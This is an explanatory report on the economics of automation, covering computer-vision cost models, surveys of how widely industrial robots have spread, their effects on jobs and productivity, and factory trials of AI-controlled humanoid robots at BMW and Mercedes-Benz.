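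They then estimated the cost of building a system as accurate as a competent worker and running it for five years. They compared this with what each firm would pay people to do the task over the same period:

Labour cost per year = pay per worker × share of time spent on the task × number of workers

Pay includes benefits, and the calculation discounts later years at 5%. A firm automates the task if the system costs less than the labour.

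Engineering is a large part of the system's cost. Svanberg and colleagues assume $1,765,000 to build and install it and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Spread over five years, these two costs alone come to about $630,000 a year. A bakery would need about 150 bakers for automatic checking to save that much.

Tasks that computer vision could do account for 1.6% of the pay in American non-farm businesses. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that make up 23% of that pay, or about 0.4% of all pay. The 23% figure, which applies only to vision tasks, was later used by the economist Daron Acemoglu in a forecast of AI's effect on productivity.

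#### Scale and falling costs

The result holds up fairly well when individual assumptions change. Svanberg and colleagues separately tried cutting engineering costs by 80%, halving the price of data and lowering the accuracy required. None of these changes raised the 23% above 33%. A "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team raised it to 49%. The bakery would then need about 38 bakers.

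The main obstacle is that the work is spread thinly over many firms. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system could serve every firm in the country that needs the same task, tasks accounting for 88% of the exposed pay would be worth automating. Most of that gain would come from sharing systems among firms in the same industry.

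Svanberg and colleagues doubt that shared systems will spread quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans, although O\*NET puts both under one task. Vendors have to persuade customers one by one, and firms may not want to hand over their data. In the team's simulations, vision systems automate a significant part of the work within ten years if the reach of shared systems grows by 20% a year. At 5% a year, reaching the full potential takes decades.

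They also simulated falling costs for firms that build their own systems. If costs fell by 50% a year from 2022, half of the exposed pay would be worth automating by 2026. If they fell by 10% a year, the share would still be less than half in 2042. Progress is slow because potential savings vary so widely that some tasks would not justify a $1,000 system and others would justify a $100 million one. Each halving of the cost therefore makes a similar, fairly small number of additional tasks worth automating.

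This is evidence against a sudden wave of adoption as integration gets cheaper. In the robot example, a wave would require many plants to have about the same number of changeovers. If plants vary as much as the firms in this study, they would adopt robots gradually as integration costs fall. Sharing could speed up adoption, because it spreads the cost of one system over many firms.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article by members of the team, describes a disruptive first wave of automation, covering tasks that are already worth automating, and a slower second phase that has to wait for new business models or large cost cuts. The second phase is small for computer vision alone. If costs fell by 50% a year, firms would automate 6–8% of the pay for exposed tasks in each of the peak years, or about 0.1% of all pay.

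The cost estimates are the weakest part of the study. Svanberg and colleagues take their engineering figures from one project, which predicted time series rather than interpreting images, and apply them to every task. About 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy, which is beyond the range of the data behind their cost model. They also assume that a firm either automates a task completely or not at all, and that it doesn't reorganise the work to suit the machine.

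### Newer estimates

Some of the same researchers have since dropped the all-or-nothing assumption, in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). In their model, a firm can build a less accurate system and have people handle the cases it cannot settle. This is often cheaper, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. For a task with 500 categories, such as identifying species, a small system replaces about 35% of the labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training and a model 20 times as large replaces 75%.

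Li and colleagues find that firms acting alone would automate 10.8% of the exposed pay, mostly through partial automation, with full automation accounting for only 2.4%. They seem to count almost 4% of all pay as exposed, compared with 1.6% in the older study, so their 10.8% comes to about 0.4% of all pay, roughly the same as before. The lower share of exposed pay therefore does not mean that computer vision has become less attractive since 2024.

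Sharing makes an even bigger difference in the new model. If each industry group shared its systems, 96.7% of the exposed pay would be worth automating, and a single system for the whole economy would raise this to 99.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice, not just a step towards full automation. Their results support this mainly for firms that build their own systems, because with systems shared across the economy, full automation is the cheapest choice for 95.8% of the exposed pay.

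Neither study shows what a vision system costs in 2026, because Li and colleagues take their engineering, data and computing costs from the 2024 paper. General-purpose AI models that can interpret images have improved quickly, although Svanberg and colleagues had expected progress to slow. A firm that can use such a model without modifying it does not need a $1.8 million project, and the model's developer has already spread the cost of training over many customers. For tasks where this is possible, the bare-bones and shared cases are now better guides than the 23% figure.

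Other tasks still depend on information that only the firm has. One manufacturer that Svanberg and colleagues studied wanted a vision system to identify which replacement part to ship from customers' photographs of broken ones. A general model may recognise a valve, but the manufacturer has to supply pictures of its own parts, connect the system to its catalogue and check how often it picks the wrong part.

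## Surveys and company records: how widely robots have spread

If fitting a robot into production costs several times as much as the robot itself, robots should be common in large factories and rare in small ones. Researchers who visited a few dozen firms found roughly this, but that is too few firms to represent a country. Trade statistics, government surveys and company records cover far more firms. They rarely show why a manager turned a robot down, but some of them include firms that lost business to a competitor with robots, and the researchers had little chance of visiting those firms.

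### Five million robots

The world's factories had 5 million robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The federation's president, Jane Heffner, says in The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) that the number has more than doubled in seven years.

A stock that doubles in seven years grows by 2^(1/7) − 1, or 10.4% a year. Growth was faster earlier, at about 13% a year between 2014 and 2019. A logistic curve fitted to both the 13% and the latest rate of 9% has a ceiling of about 11 million robots and takes 29 years to rise from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. If growth in 2025 had been 10%, the ceiling would be about 14 million. The estimate is too sensitive to small changes in growth for forecasters to rely on.

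The stock is also partly an assumption, because the IFR adds up past sales and assumes that each robot works for 12 years and then leaves service. It does not inspect factories, so it would have counted the Screwmatics robot as in use throughout its years in the corner. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock rose by only about 400,000, so by the IFR's method nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

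China installed 354,000 new industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and 20% more than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). All other countries together installed about 246,000, compared with about 247,000 in 2024. China therefore accounted for all of the 11% growth in worldwide installations, although some other markets grew too. Jungco (2026), in *Factory Robots Hit 5 Million as Asia Drives Growth*, names India as one of Asia's fastest-growing markets.

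Three industries installed 72% of China's new robots. Electrical and electronics firms installed 96,400, carmakers and their suppliers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. Of the three, metal and machinery firms are the most similar to the Ohio shops in the MIT study, and their installations rose by 44% in a year. Chinese robot makers supplied 55% of all the new robots in the country. Xinhua reports that the IFR expects installations in China to grow by an average of 5–10% a year through 2029, well below the 20% growth in 2025.

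The IFR also publishes robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In November 2026 it put the world average at 152, with South Korea at 1,066, Singapore at 873 and Germany at 469. *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*, an IFR release from earlier that year, gives 1,220 for South Korea, 307 for the United States and only 166 for China, which has a very large manufacturing workforce. South Korea's density is unlikely to have fallen by an eighth within months, so the IFR has probably revised its figures, and small differences between countries mean little.

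### How many American firms use robots

The best American figures on robot adoption come from the Annual Business Survey, which the Census Bureau runs with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The 2023 survey, which asked about 2022, is the newest with results on robots. The first tables from the following survey, in NCSES's *Annual Business Survey* (2026), contain none. NCSES reports that the 2023 questionnaire went to 850,000 businesses, including every firm with more than 500 employees, and that 62% responded. Statisticians weighted the answers to represent 4.9 million employers.

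*The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay in the newsletter The Body Problem, compares robots in the 2023 survey with two other production technologies.

| Firms' answers for 2022 | All firms | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Use specialised software | 32% | 31% |
| Use specialised equipment | 13% | 30% |
| Use robots | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Robots "not applicable to this business" | 71% | 55% |

The 1.3% figure is a poor measure of how far robots have spread, because the survey includes dentists and law firms. The 55% of manufacturers who answered "not applicable" are harder to interpret. Some make things that no robot on the market can handle. Others may have decided against robots because of the installation cost, but the questionnaire had no option for that answer. If "not applicable" was accurate for all 55%, about 18% of the remaining manufacturers used robots.

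Robot use rose with firm size, from 0.8% of firms with one to four employees to 21.5% of those with 25,000 or more. This is partly because few tiny firms make anything, so the essay considers only firms that thought robots applied to them. Among these, about 19% of the smallest firms used robots, compared with 79% of the largest. For software, the figures were 78% and 92%. The wider gap for robots fits the managers' account of integration. The figures for the largest firms rest on a few hundred answers and have wide margins of error. A firm is also more likely to call robots applicable once it has one.

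Earlier surveys asked different questions, so they can't be used to measure growth. NCSES's *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services* implies that 1.8% of firms used robots at some point in 2016–18. For 2020, the figures are 3.4% of firms that had recently introduced a new product (NCSES's *Use of business technologies by product innovating companies, by type*) and 0.7% of the far more numerous firms that had not (NCSES's *Use of business technologies by non-product innovating companies, by type*), or 0.9% overall. Robot use probably did not halve by 2020 and then recover to 1.3%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the same single-plant manufacturers' answers to this survey and another Census survey, and found that many seemed to contradict themselves. Statistics Canada's *Robotics Technologies Adoption* gives a similarly low figure of 2.0% of the enterprises surveyed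 in 2022, using a definition that also covers automatic vehicles and some AI systems.

### Plants and workers

Surveys of individual plants are more useful for comparison with factory visits. According to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, 6.4% of manufacturing plants in the 2022 Economic Census had a robot, and those plants employed a quarter of all manufacturing workers. The two shares imply that the average plant with robots employs about five times as many people as the average plant without. The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* calls the data experimental. It counts a plant as having robots if the plant has working robots, has bought any or has spent money on them.

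The Census Bureau describes workers in these plants as "exposed" to robots, but forecasters use the word differently. By the Census Bureau's definition, a payroll clerk in a car plant with robots is exposed even if no robot could do the clerk's job.

The Annual Survey of Manufactures found robots in 9.8% of plants in 2018 and 11.1% in 2019. Its forms went only to plants from the larger third of the country's roughly 289,000, whereas the Economic Census covers small plants more fully, so the drop to 6.4% in the census does not mean that factories were getting rid of robots. The share of workers employed at plants with robots is a better guide because small plants hardly affect it. It was 22.5% in 2018, 25.7% in 2019 and about a quarter in 2022.

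Over those last three years, robots seem not to have reached many new groups of workers. Yet the American robot stock kept growing and reached a record 381,964 in 2023, according to American Machinist's *New Robot Installations Dropped in Latest Summary* (2024). If the surveys are comparable, most of the additional robots went to plants that already had some, so the growth would be hard to notice on a tour of small machine shops.

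American businesses spent $12.96 billion on robotic equipment in 2022, only 1.1% of their equipment spending, according to the Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment*. Manufacturers accounted for $3.9 billion, according to the Economic Census. Plants with roughly 100 to 500 workers spent $1.4 billion of the manufacturing total, more than any other size group. They are large enough to afford a robotic workcell and much more numerous than the largest plants.

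Other advanced technologies reach more workers than robots do. Haltiwanger, Kroff, Acemoglu and colleagues (2022) used answers from more than 300,000 firms to study robots, AI, dedicated equipment, specialised software and cloud computing. The share of manufacturing workers at firms using each technology ranged from 22% to 72%. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) treats such figures as upper limits, because many people at these firms never work with the technology. It reports that 52% of manufacturing workers were at firms using at least one of the five for automation.

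### How most factories can lack robots

The United States has about 382,000 industrial robots and 289,000 factories, an average of 1.3 robots per factory. But only 6.4% of factories, about 18,500, have any robots, and those average roughly 21 each. The calculation mixes figures from different years and doesn't account for robots outside manufacturing, but no plausible correction would change the conclusion that robots are concentrated in a small share of factories.

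About 6% of American factories have robots, and those factories employ 25% of factory workers. They have about 1,230 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every eight people, which is higher than South Korea's national average.

At the 8.3% adoption rate for all manufacturers, about three of the 34 small and mid-sized firms the MIT team visited would have used robots. By Aeppel's count, six did. A higher number is to be expected, because most of the firms were much larger than a typical American manufacturer. The national survey supports the team's conclusion that robots were scarce in small and mid-sized firms in the late 2010s.

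Robot adoption varied with both plant size and industry. Robots were present in 1.6% of plants with five workers or fewer and in 41% of those with at least 1,000, so even among the largest plants most had none. In transportation equipment, which includes cars and aircraft, 15% of plants had robots, and those plants employed 49% of the industry's workers.

### Robot hubs

Robots also cluster by place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used 2018 data on about 35,000 plants to map robots across America's core-based statistical areas, each a city or town with its commuter belt. The top tenth of areas had over 77% of all robots. In half of the areas, almost no plant reported having one.

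Much of this reflects where car factories are. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each industry's rate of robot use in an area with its national rate, and averaged the differences across industries. They call an area a robot hub if it is in the top quarter on this measure and at least 20 of its plants answered the survey. Robot use varied widely even within one industry. Among makers of cars and other transport equipment, fewer than 1% of plants had robots in the bottom quarter of states, compared with 39% in the top quarter.

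An area with at least one integrator was 20–25 percentage points more likely to be a hub than a similar area without one. This fits the European companies' complaint that there were too few integrators, and it is more favourable to integrators than the Ohio owners' stories about them. But integrators also set up where they expect customers, so the figure does not show how many robots a new integrator would bring. Hubs also had more union members. Unions may have helped to bring in robots, as at the Norwegian food plants, or employers facing strong unions may want robots more.

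Plants were more likely to use robots if others nearby in the same industry did. Mansfield's imitation model would predict this pattern if managers mainly copy or hire workers from firms they can visit. Local imitation can slow national diffusion, because adoption has to start again in each new cluster of plants. The data cannot separate imitation from a shared cause, such as a large customer that wants all its suppliers to use robots.

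In the version published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues report that plants with robots pay less per worker than other plants. The lower average may reflect the mix of jobs, because these plants also employ a larger share of production workers, who usually earn less than engineers and office staff. Although the result seems to contradict the idea that low pay keeps robots out, it is not evidence that low pay for machine operators makes robots worthwhile.

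### What happens at companies that buy robots

Most American firms that used robots said in the 2023 survey that robots had not changed their number of workers. Of all users, 9.5% reported more workers and 8.1% reported fewer, a difference that the Census Bureau (2025) does not consider statistically significant. About half of users, 50.8%, gave automating human tasks as a reason for using robots, and more than 40% cited better goods or better processes.

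Managers may not know what their workforce would have been without the robot. Economists try to estimate this from several years of company records. They have to account for selection, because a firm that buys robots has often been growing already, and its later growth may have nothing to do with the robots.

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt robots. After adjusting for these differences, Koch and colleagues estimate that adoption raised output by 20–25% within four years and employment by about 10%, so adopters needed fewer workers per unit of output. Labour's share of costs fell by 5–7 percentage points.

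A firm's total employment can hide changes in who works there. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) used Danish records that link workers to their employers. Firms that adopted robots expanded, but shed production workers and hired technical staff. Using a model of the whole labour market, Humlum estimated that robots raised average real wages by 0.8% but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by 5–6%. Older production workers lost the most, because younger ones had more time to change occupation.

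*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) examines Dutch firms in years when their spending on automation jumped. People already employed there became more likely to leave and spent more days out of work. Over five years they lost roughly a tenth of one year's pay in total. The losses built up gradually and were much smaller than those after mass layoffs. The spending covers services bought from outside suppliers, including software, so these results concern automation in general.

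#### Productivity and management

*Buying robots does not always make factories more productive* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Dezhuang Hu and Tang Li, who used the China Employer–Employee Survey and estimated that robots raised productivity by 6.2%. They measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, machinery and other inputs combined. A firm that merely replaces workers with expensive equipment can raise its output per worker without raising its total factor productivity.

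The gain was statistically significant only among firms with above-median management scores, though the other firms may also have gained by an amount too small to detect. Monitoring, targets and incentives for managers all strengthened the gain, while incentives for other staff made no significant difference. Small firms generally gained less than large ones, but this gap disappeared among well-managed firms, which is encouraging for a small shop that already has a suitable job for a robot. The role of management also fits what Helper and colleagues saw at car suppliers, where good plants kept improving a robot's work after installation.

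Economic forecasters have to multiply the 6.2% by new adopters' share of output. If firms producing another 10% of manufacturing output bought robots and gained as much, manufacturing productivity would rise by about 0.6%, or 0.06% a year over ten years.

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) reports a much larger effect. It compares industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Labour productivity includes the effect of giving each worker more equipment, which explains some of the difference. Industry totals also include the gain when customers move from less productive firms to adopters, which comparisons of individual firms miss. The smaller figure is therefore probably too low as a guide to a whole industry, while the larger one comes from a period when carmakers and electronics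 firms still had many easy uses for robots.

### Jobs lost at other firms

A firm that adopts robots can add jobs while its industry loses them, because customers who move to the adopter leave its competitors. Suppose five firms each employ 100 people and make 100 units. One buys robots, raises its output by 25 units and hires ten people, in line with the Spanish estimates. If total demand does not grow, the other four lose 25 units of sales and, at one worker per unit, 25 jobs, so the industry loses 15 jobs overall. If the adopter's lower prices increase total demand by 15 units, the competitors lose only ten jobs and total employment in the industry does not change.

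Koch and colleagues found substantial job losses at Spanish firms that did not adopt robots. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo identified 598 robot adopters among 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. These adopters made up 1% of the firms but 20% of the employment, an even greater concentration than in the United States. They took on more workers, but their competitors lost so many that robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall.

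Interviews are a poor way to find out whether firms with robots take business from competitors. Nobody recorded whose orders the Ohio car-parts supplier with 105 robots had won, and a competitor that shrank might have blamed a lost contract without knowing that robots had helped the winner bid lower. As Waldman-Brown recognised, interviews also miss firms that have closed. The Annual Business Survey has a similar gap, because it covers only firms still in business at the end of the year and asks about changes inside the firm.

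#### Local labour markets

Researchers can avoid the problem by studying places instead of firms. A local employment figure includes adopters, competitors, closed factories and the shops where laid-off workers used to spend money. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied American commuting zones from 1990 to 2007 in *Robots and Jobs*, the published version of the 2017 study that Waldman-Brown criticised. They had no count of robots for each zone, so they assigned each industry's growth in robot use to zones according to the industries people worked in. To reduce the risk that an American boom or slump was affecting both robot adoption and employment, they used the spread of robots in European industries as a guide.

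One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot across the country, and reduced wages by 0.42%. The losses were about twice as large in the zone that received the robot, but other places gained from cheaper goods.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' robot-hub data show enormous differences between places, which supports Waldman-Brown's objection that this method assumes uniform robot use within an industry. They also compared their directly measured hubs with the changes in employment and wages from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, and found no statistically significant link with employment. Hubs tended to be in places where wages had grown more slowly, though this link weakened once the researchers controlled for integrators, unions and other local characteristics. The comparison is a weak test of Acemoglu and Restrepo's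 result, because it sets robots in use in 2018 against changes that ended in 2007 and does not try to isolate the effect of the robots.

German results differ more sharply. Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used a similar local method and found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Existing factory workers tended to stay with their employers and take on new tasks. The losses fell mostly on young people entering the labour market, because factories hired fewer of them.

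| Evidence | At firms that automated | Beyond those firms |
|---|---|---|
| MIT visits, United States | Almost no layoffs | Not studied |
| Census Bureau, United States | Usually no change in worker numbers | Not studied |
| Koch and colleagues, Spain | About 10% more jobs | Job losses at firms without robots |
| Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, France | More jobs | Larger losses at competitors |
| Humlum, Denmark | Fewer production workers, more technical staff | Production workers' pay down, average pay up |
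| Bessen and colleagues, Netherlands | Existing workers more likely to leave | Not studied |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, United States | Not studied separately | About 3.3 fewer jobs per robot |
| Dauth and colleagues, Germany | Existing workers tended to stay | Factory jobs lost, service jobs gained |

Findings from the factory visits match the first column in most countries, but the reassuring findings about jobs conflict with the second column, which is the one that matters for a national forecast. Forecasters should therefore use the visits to judge how fast firms will buy robots, and regional or industry-wide studies to judge the effect on employment.

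Even the most pessimistic of these estimates implies small national job losses at the current pace of installation. If all of the roughly 38,500 robots installed in the United States in 2025 added to the number in use, and each eliminated 3.3 jobs, the total loss would be about 127,000 jobs, less than 0.1% of American employment. Faster adoption would raise that figure proportionally, and the number of jobs lost per robot could also change if newer robots do different work from the welding and assembly machines of 1990 to 2007.

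## Trials of AI-driven robots in working factories

Most of the robots in these surveys and in the factories researchers visited repeat movements that an engineer programmed. Carmakers are now testing robots that run on general AI models, which learn a job from examples and adjust to what the robot's cameras show. Such models could remove some of the engineering work that makes robots too expensive for small shops. So far, the trials have involved a few simple jobs in large car plants, and the companies have published little about how often a person had to help.

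### From images to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and produces commands for a robot's motors. Kube and colleagues describe how these models convert images, words and movements into a common format, such as the tokens language models use for pieces of text, so that one model can learn from all three.

Suppose a worker tells the robot to put a bracket in a box. The model predicts a short movement towards the bracket, the robot makes that movement, and the cameras supply new images for the next prediction. If the bracket slides, the gripper can follow it, whereas a robot with a fixed program would close its gripper where the bracket used to be.

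Developers first train the model on a large, varied dataset, then train it further on the job it will do, a step they call post-training. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also pairs its VLA with a separate planning model. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the planner works out the steps of a longer job and tracks the robot's progress on live video, while the VLA controls the movements.

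Kube and colleagues rank methods of controlling robots on five levels. At the lowest level, the robot follows a fixed path. Current models have reached the fourth level, where a broadly trained model can learn a new job with little extra engineering. At the fifth, the robot would need only an instruction or a demonstration to take on a new job, like an experienced worker.

### What the models could make cheaper

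The most obvious saving is in programming, because engineers can collect examples of a job instead of writing out each movement. When the product changes, they collect new examples, and a robot with a versatile hand may not need a new gripper. A factory could also do without some fixtures and inlays.

High-mix producers would gain most from this. The high-mix plant in the earlier payback example takes 20 years to recover the cost of its workcell. If a VLA cut the cost of each changeover from $10,000 to $1,000, payback would take 4.3 years. If it also halved integration costs, payback would take 2.7 years, and a firm that wants its money back within three years would buy the workcell. These estimates assume that the new robot costs no more than the old one and is as reliable, which the trials so far have not established.

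Controlling a robot with a vision-language-action model (VLA) does not remove the work of putting up a safety fence or connecting the robot to a 20-year-old press, and it may make safety approval harder. A conventional robot repeats the same path, so an integrator can check in advance where the arm will go, but the path of a VLA-controlled arm depends on its camera images.

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can also receive dangerous ones. Google DeepMind tests its models with hundreds of harmful requests that look like normal ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for an earlier model, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). Argon helps engineers develop robots. A separate vision-language-action model (VLA) moves them, and the score does not apply to it.

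### The Mercedes-Benz trial

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new vision-language-action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. Mercedes-Benz had tried the model on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The model controlled an Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the Texas company Apptronik. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. Google DeepMind reports a success rate of 96% and describes the project as a proof of concept.

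That is much better than the company's general laboratory results from a few months earlier. In July, a humanoid running the previous version picked things up from a table in 68% of attempts and from the floor in 46%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It completed a task with a ziplock bag in only 40% of attempts. Google DeepMind reports that the new version raised success rates by 30–100% across more than 200 laboratory tasks, but even a doubling would bring the ziplock figure to only 80%.

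The Mercedes robot probably did better because it had trained for one job. The journalist 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of post-training had brought large gains and that performance fell only slightly on the real production line.

A few weeks is not obviously faster than conventional integration. The electronics maker that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed said integration takes several weeks, or a few days with detailed digital models. AI-driven robots may save time later, if a robot that has learned one job can learn the next more quickly. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one of its smaller models can adapt to a new type of robot with a few hours of data. However, a factory needs a robot that reaches 96% on a production line, which is a different achievement from adapting to a new body.

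The companies did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving. A buyer would need the number of attempts to judge how precise the 96% figure is. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%.

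### What a 4% failure rate costs

On a line that handles 1,000 parts in an eight-hour shift, a robot with a 96% success rate would fail 40 times, or once every 12 minutes. After each failure, the robot may be able to try again by itself, or a person may have to pick up the part and restart the machine.

If each recovery takes a person one minute, recoveries take 40 minutes a shift, and one worker could look after several robots. At five minutes each, they take 200 minutes, or more than 40% of the shift, and cancel much of the saving in labour. An unnoticed failure could be worse, because the wrong bracket would reach the people assembling the car.

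Factories have no single standard for reliability, but the humanoid developer Figure AI has published its targets for one job at a BMW plant, where its robot loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. According to the company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot was supposed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and complete shifts without anyone having to pause or reset it.

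The robot's success rate on each part must be higher than the target for the whole three-part cycle, because one misplaced part makes the cycle fail. If errors are independent, the robot must place 99.67% of parts correctly, which allows 3.3 failures in 1,000 parts. A robot that placed 96% of parts correctly would complete only 88% of cycles and would misplace about 12 times as many parts as the target allows. To have an even chance of placing 1,000 parts without a failure, a robot would need a success rate of 99.93%.

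The comparison also depends on what Google DeepMind counted as a success, which the reports on the Mercedes trial do not define. If a success meant filling a whole container with ten brackets, a 96% success rate per container would be 99.6% per bracket, close to Figure AI's target.

Some buyers would accept less, like the warehouse managers willing to take a robot 85% as good as a person. A mistake in a warehouse may delay only one order, but a missing part in a car plant can stop a whole line, so an unreliable robot is much harder to use there.

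### BMW's humanoids

BMW has published more about its trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 robots loaded parts into the welding fixture in 2025. A conventional six-axis robot then did the welding, according to Assembly Magazine. People normally do the loading, and the robot had to place the parts within 5 millimetres of the right position in two seconds, as heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* reports.

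BMW Group reports that over ten months the robot worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. BMW does not give a success rate or the number of times a person had to step in.

Its totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which took an average of 150 seconds each. Figure AI's requirement was 84 seconds, including 37 for loading, so the robot averaged 56% of the required pace. Some of the difference may be time spent waiting for parts or for the welding robots, so the average does not prove that the humanoid itself was too slow.

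The 1,250 hours also amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 five-day weeks, although ten months contain about 43 weeks. In February 2025 Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for its first customer, BMW. BMW told Fortune (2025) that only one robot was working at a time and that it was practising outside production hours, which may explain part of the gap. The work moved into live production in March, still with a single robot doing the same limited job.

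BMW found that moving the robot from the laboratory to the production line went faster than expected. Movements learned in the laboratory soon worked in regular shifts, which supports the claim that AI models can reduce programming time. But BMW had to involve its IT, safety, production and logistics staff early.

BMW deliberately chose a body shop that was already highly automated and whose staff had long experience with new technology. It connected the robot to its other systems through standard interfaces, and it considers a unified data system a prerequisite for using AI effectively in production. BMW had therefore done part of the integration before the humanoid arrived. None of the small Ohio firms in Waldman-Brown's study had unified its data, so a small machine shop could not expect to start as quickly.

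#### The next trials

In June 2026 BMW announced a different job for the successor, Figure 03. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the robot takes unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them into a trolley for delivery to the assembly line in the right sequence. BMW says this kind of work is common in car plants. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the project a "first demonstration" of the robot doing a logistics job at the plant.

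Reporters who watched it that month saw slow, stiff movements, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told them the robots were "still slower than humans" but "advancing fast".

BMW is also testing AEON, a humanoid robot from the technology company Hexagon, at its plant in Leipzig. Hexagon presented the robot in June 2025. BMW assessed it on paper and in a laboratory, tried it in the plant that December, and scheduled another test for April 2026 and a pilot for that summer. Even though BMW has its own centre for this technology, it planned to start the pilot about a year after the robot was first presented, with regular use coming later.

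| Trial | Job | Running time | Success rate | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, Figure 02, 2025 | Loading sheet metal for welding | About 1,250 hours over ten months | Target of over 99% of cycles | Average of 150 seconds a cycle, against a required 84 | Target of no interventions |
| BMW, Figure 03, 2026 | Sorting parts into a trolley | Demonstration | Not given | Slower than a person | Not given |
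| Mercedes-Benz, Apollo 2, 2026 | Sorting loose brackets | Not disclosed | 96% | Not disclosed | Described as autonomous |

### How ready the models are for industry

A factory needs more from a robot than success on one task. Kube and colleagues, from the engineering company Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, drew 11 broad requirements from publications on industrial robots and divided them into the 149 criteria of their assessment. The requirements include safety, fast response, dependable perception, interaction with people and affordable integration. A language model helped produce the scores, which the researchers checked against the judgements of human experts.

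Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well on one requirement and poorly on the others. This is a serious weakness because a factory robot has to meet every requirement at once. For example, a robot that recognises every part but reacts too slowly is no use on a moving line.

The scoring was deliberately conservative, so a model may have lost marks for a feature that its developers did not describe. The assessment also predates Google DeepMind's November release. But the researchers argue that further progress depends less on better results in isolated tests than on building safety, fast response and cheap integration into complete systems, which more skilful hands alone would not achieve.

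### Whether car plants need humanoids

Ben Armstrong, a member of the original MIT team who now runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, doubts that humanoids are the right machines for these jobs. Armstrong told The New York Times that simpler, cheaper equipment can often sort parts, and called humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem." MIT News quotes Armstrong from the same interview as calling the prospect of humanoids changing the car industry "quite small".

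Some carmakers' choices support this view. At Hyundai's factory in Georgia, autonomous carts have largely replaced forklifts, and flat, wheeled robots slide under finished cars and carry them to testing. General Motors is experimenting with cobots that have arms and hands but no legs, because its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, thinks wheels can be much more useful. BMW's AEON has a human-like upper body but moves on wheels.

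Hyundai's Georgia factory opened only in 2024, however, and human-shaped robots would be most useful in older plants. A humanoid could use racks, trolleys and fixtures designed for people, so the owner would not have to rebuild the plant. At Spartanburg, for example, the humanoid worked between the parts racks and an existing welding cell. If such robots became reliable, they would ease the retrofitting problem that led Amazon to put its latest automation only in new warehouses.

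The dispute depends partly on the installed cost. In the earlier example, a $50,000 arm needs $150,000 of integration, for a total of $200,000. A humanoid that needed only $50,000 of integration could cost $150,000 for the same total. As Armstrong argues, it would still be a bad choice for jobs that a cart or conveyor can do for far less.

Developers may also be able to spread their costs over several customers. BMW and Mercedes are testing humanoids on much the same sorting job, and Hyundai plans to start with it. Carmakers have trouble keeping workers in such jobs. A developer that trained a model well for one carmaker could reuse much of the work for the others, just as sharing makes computer vision systems worthwhile for more firms.

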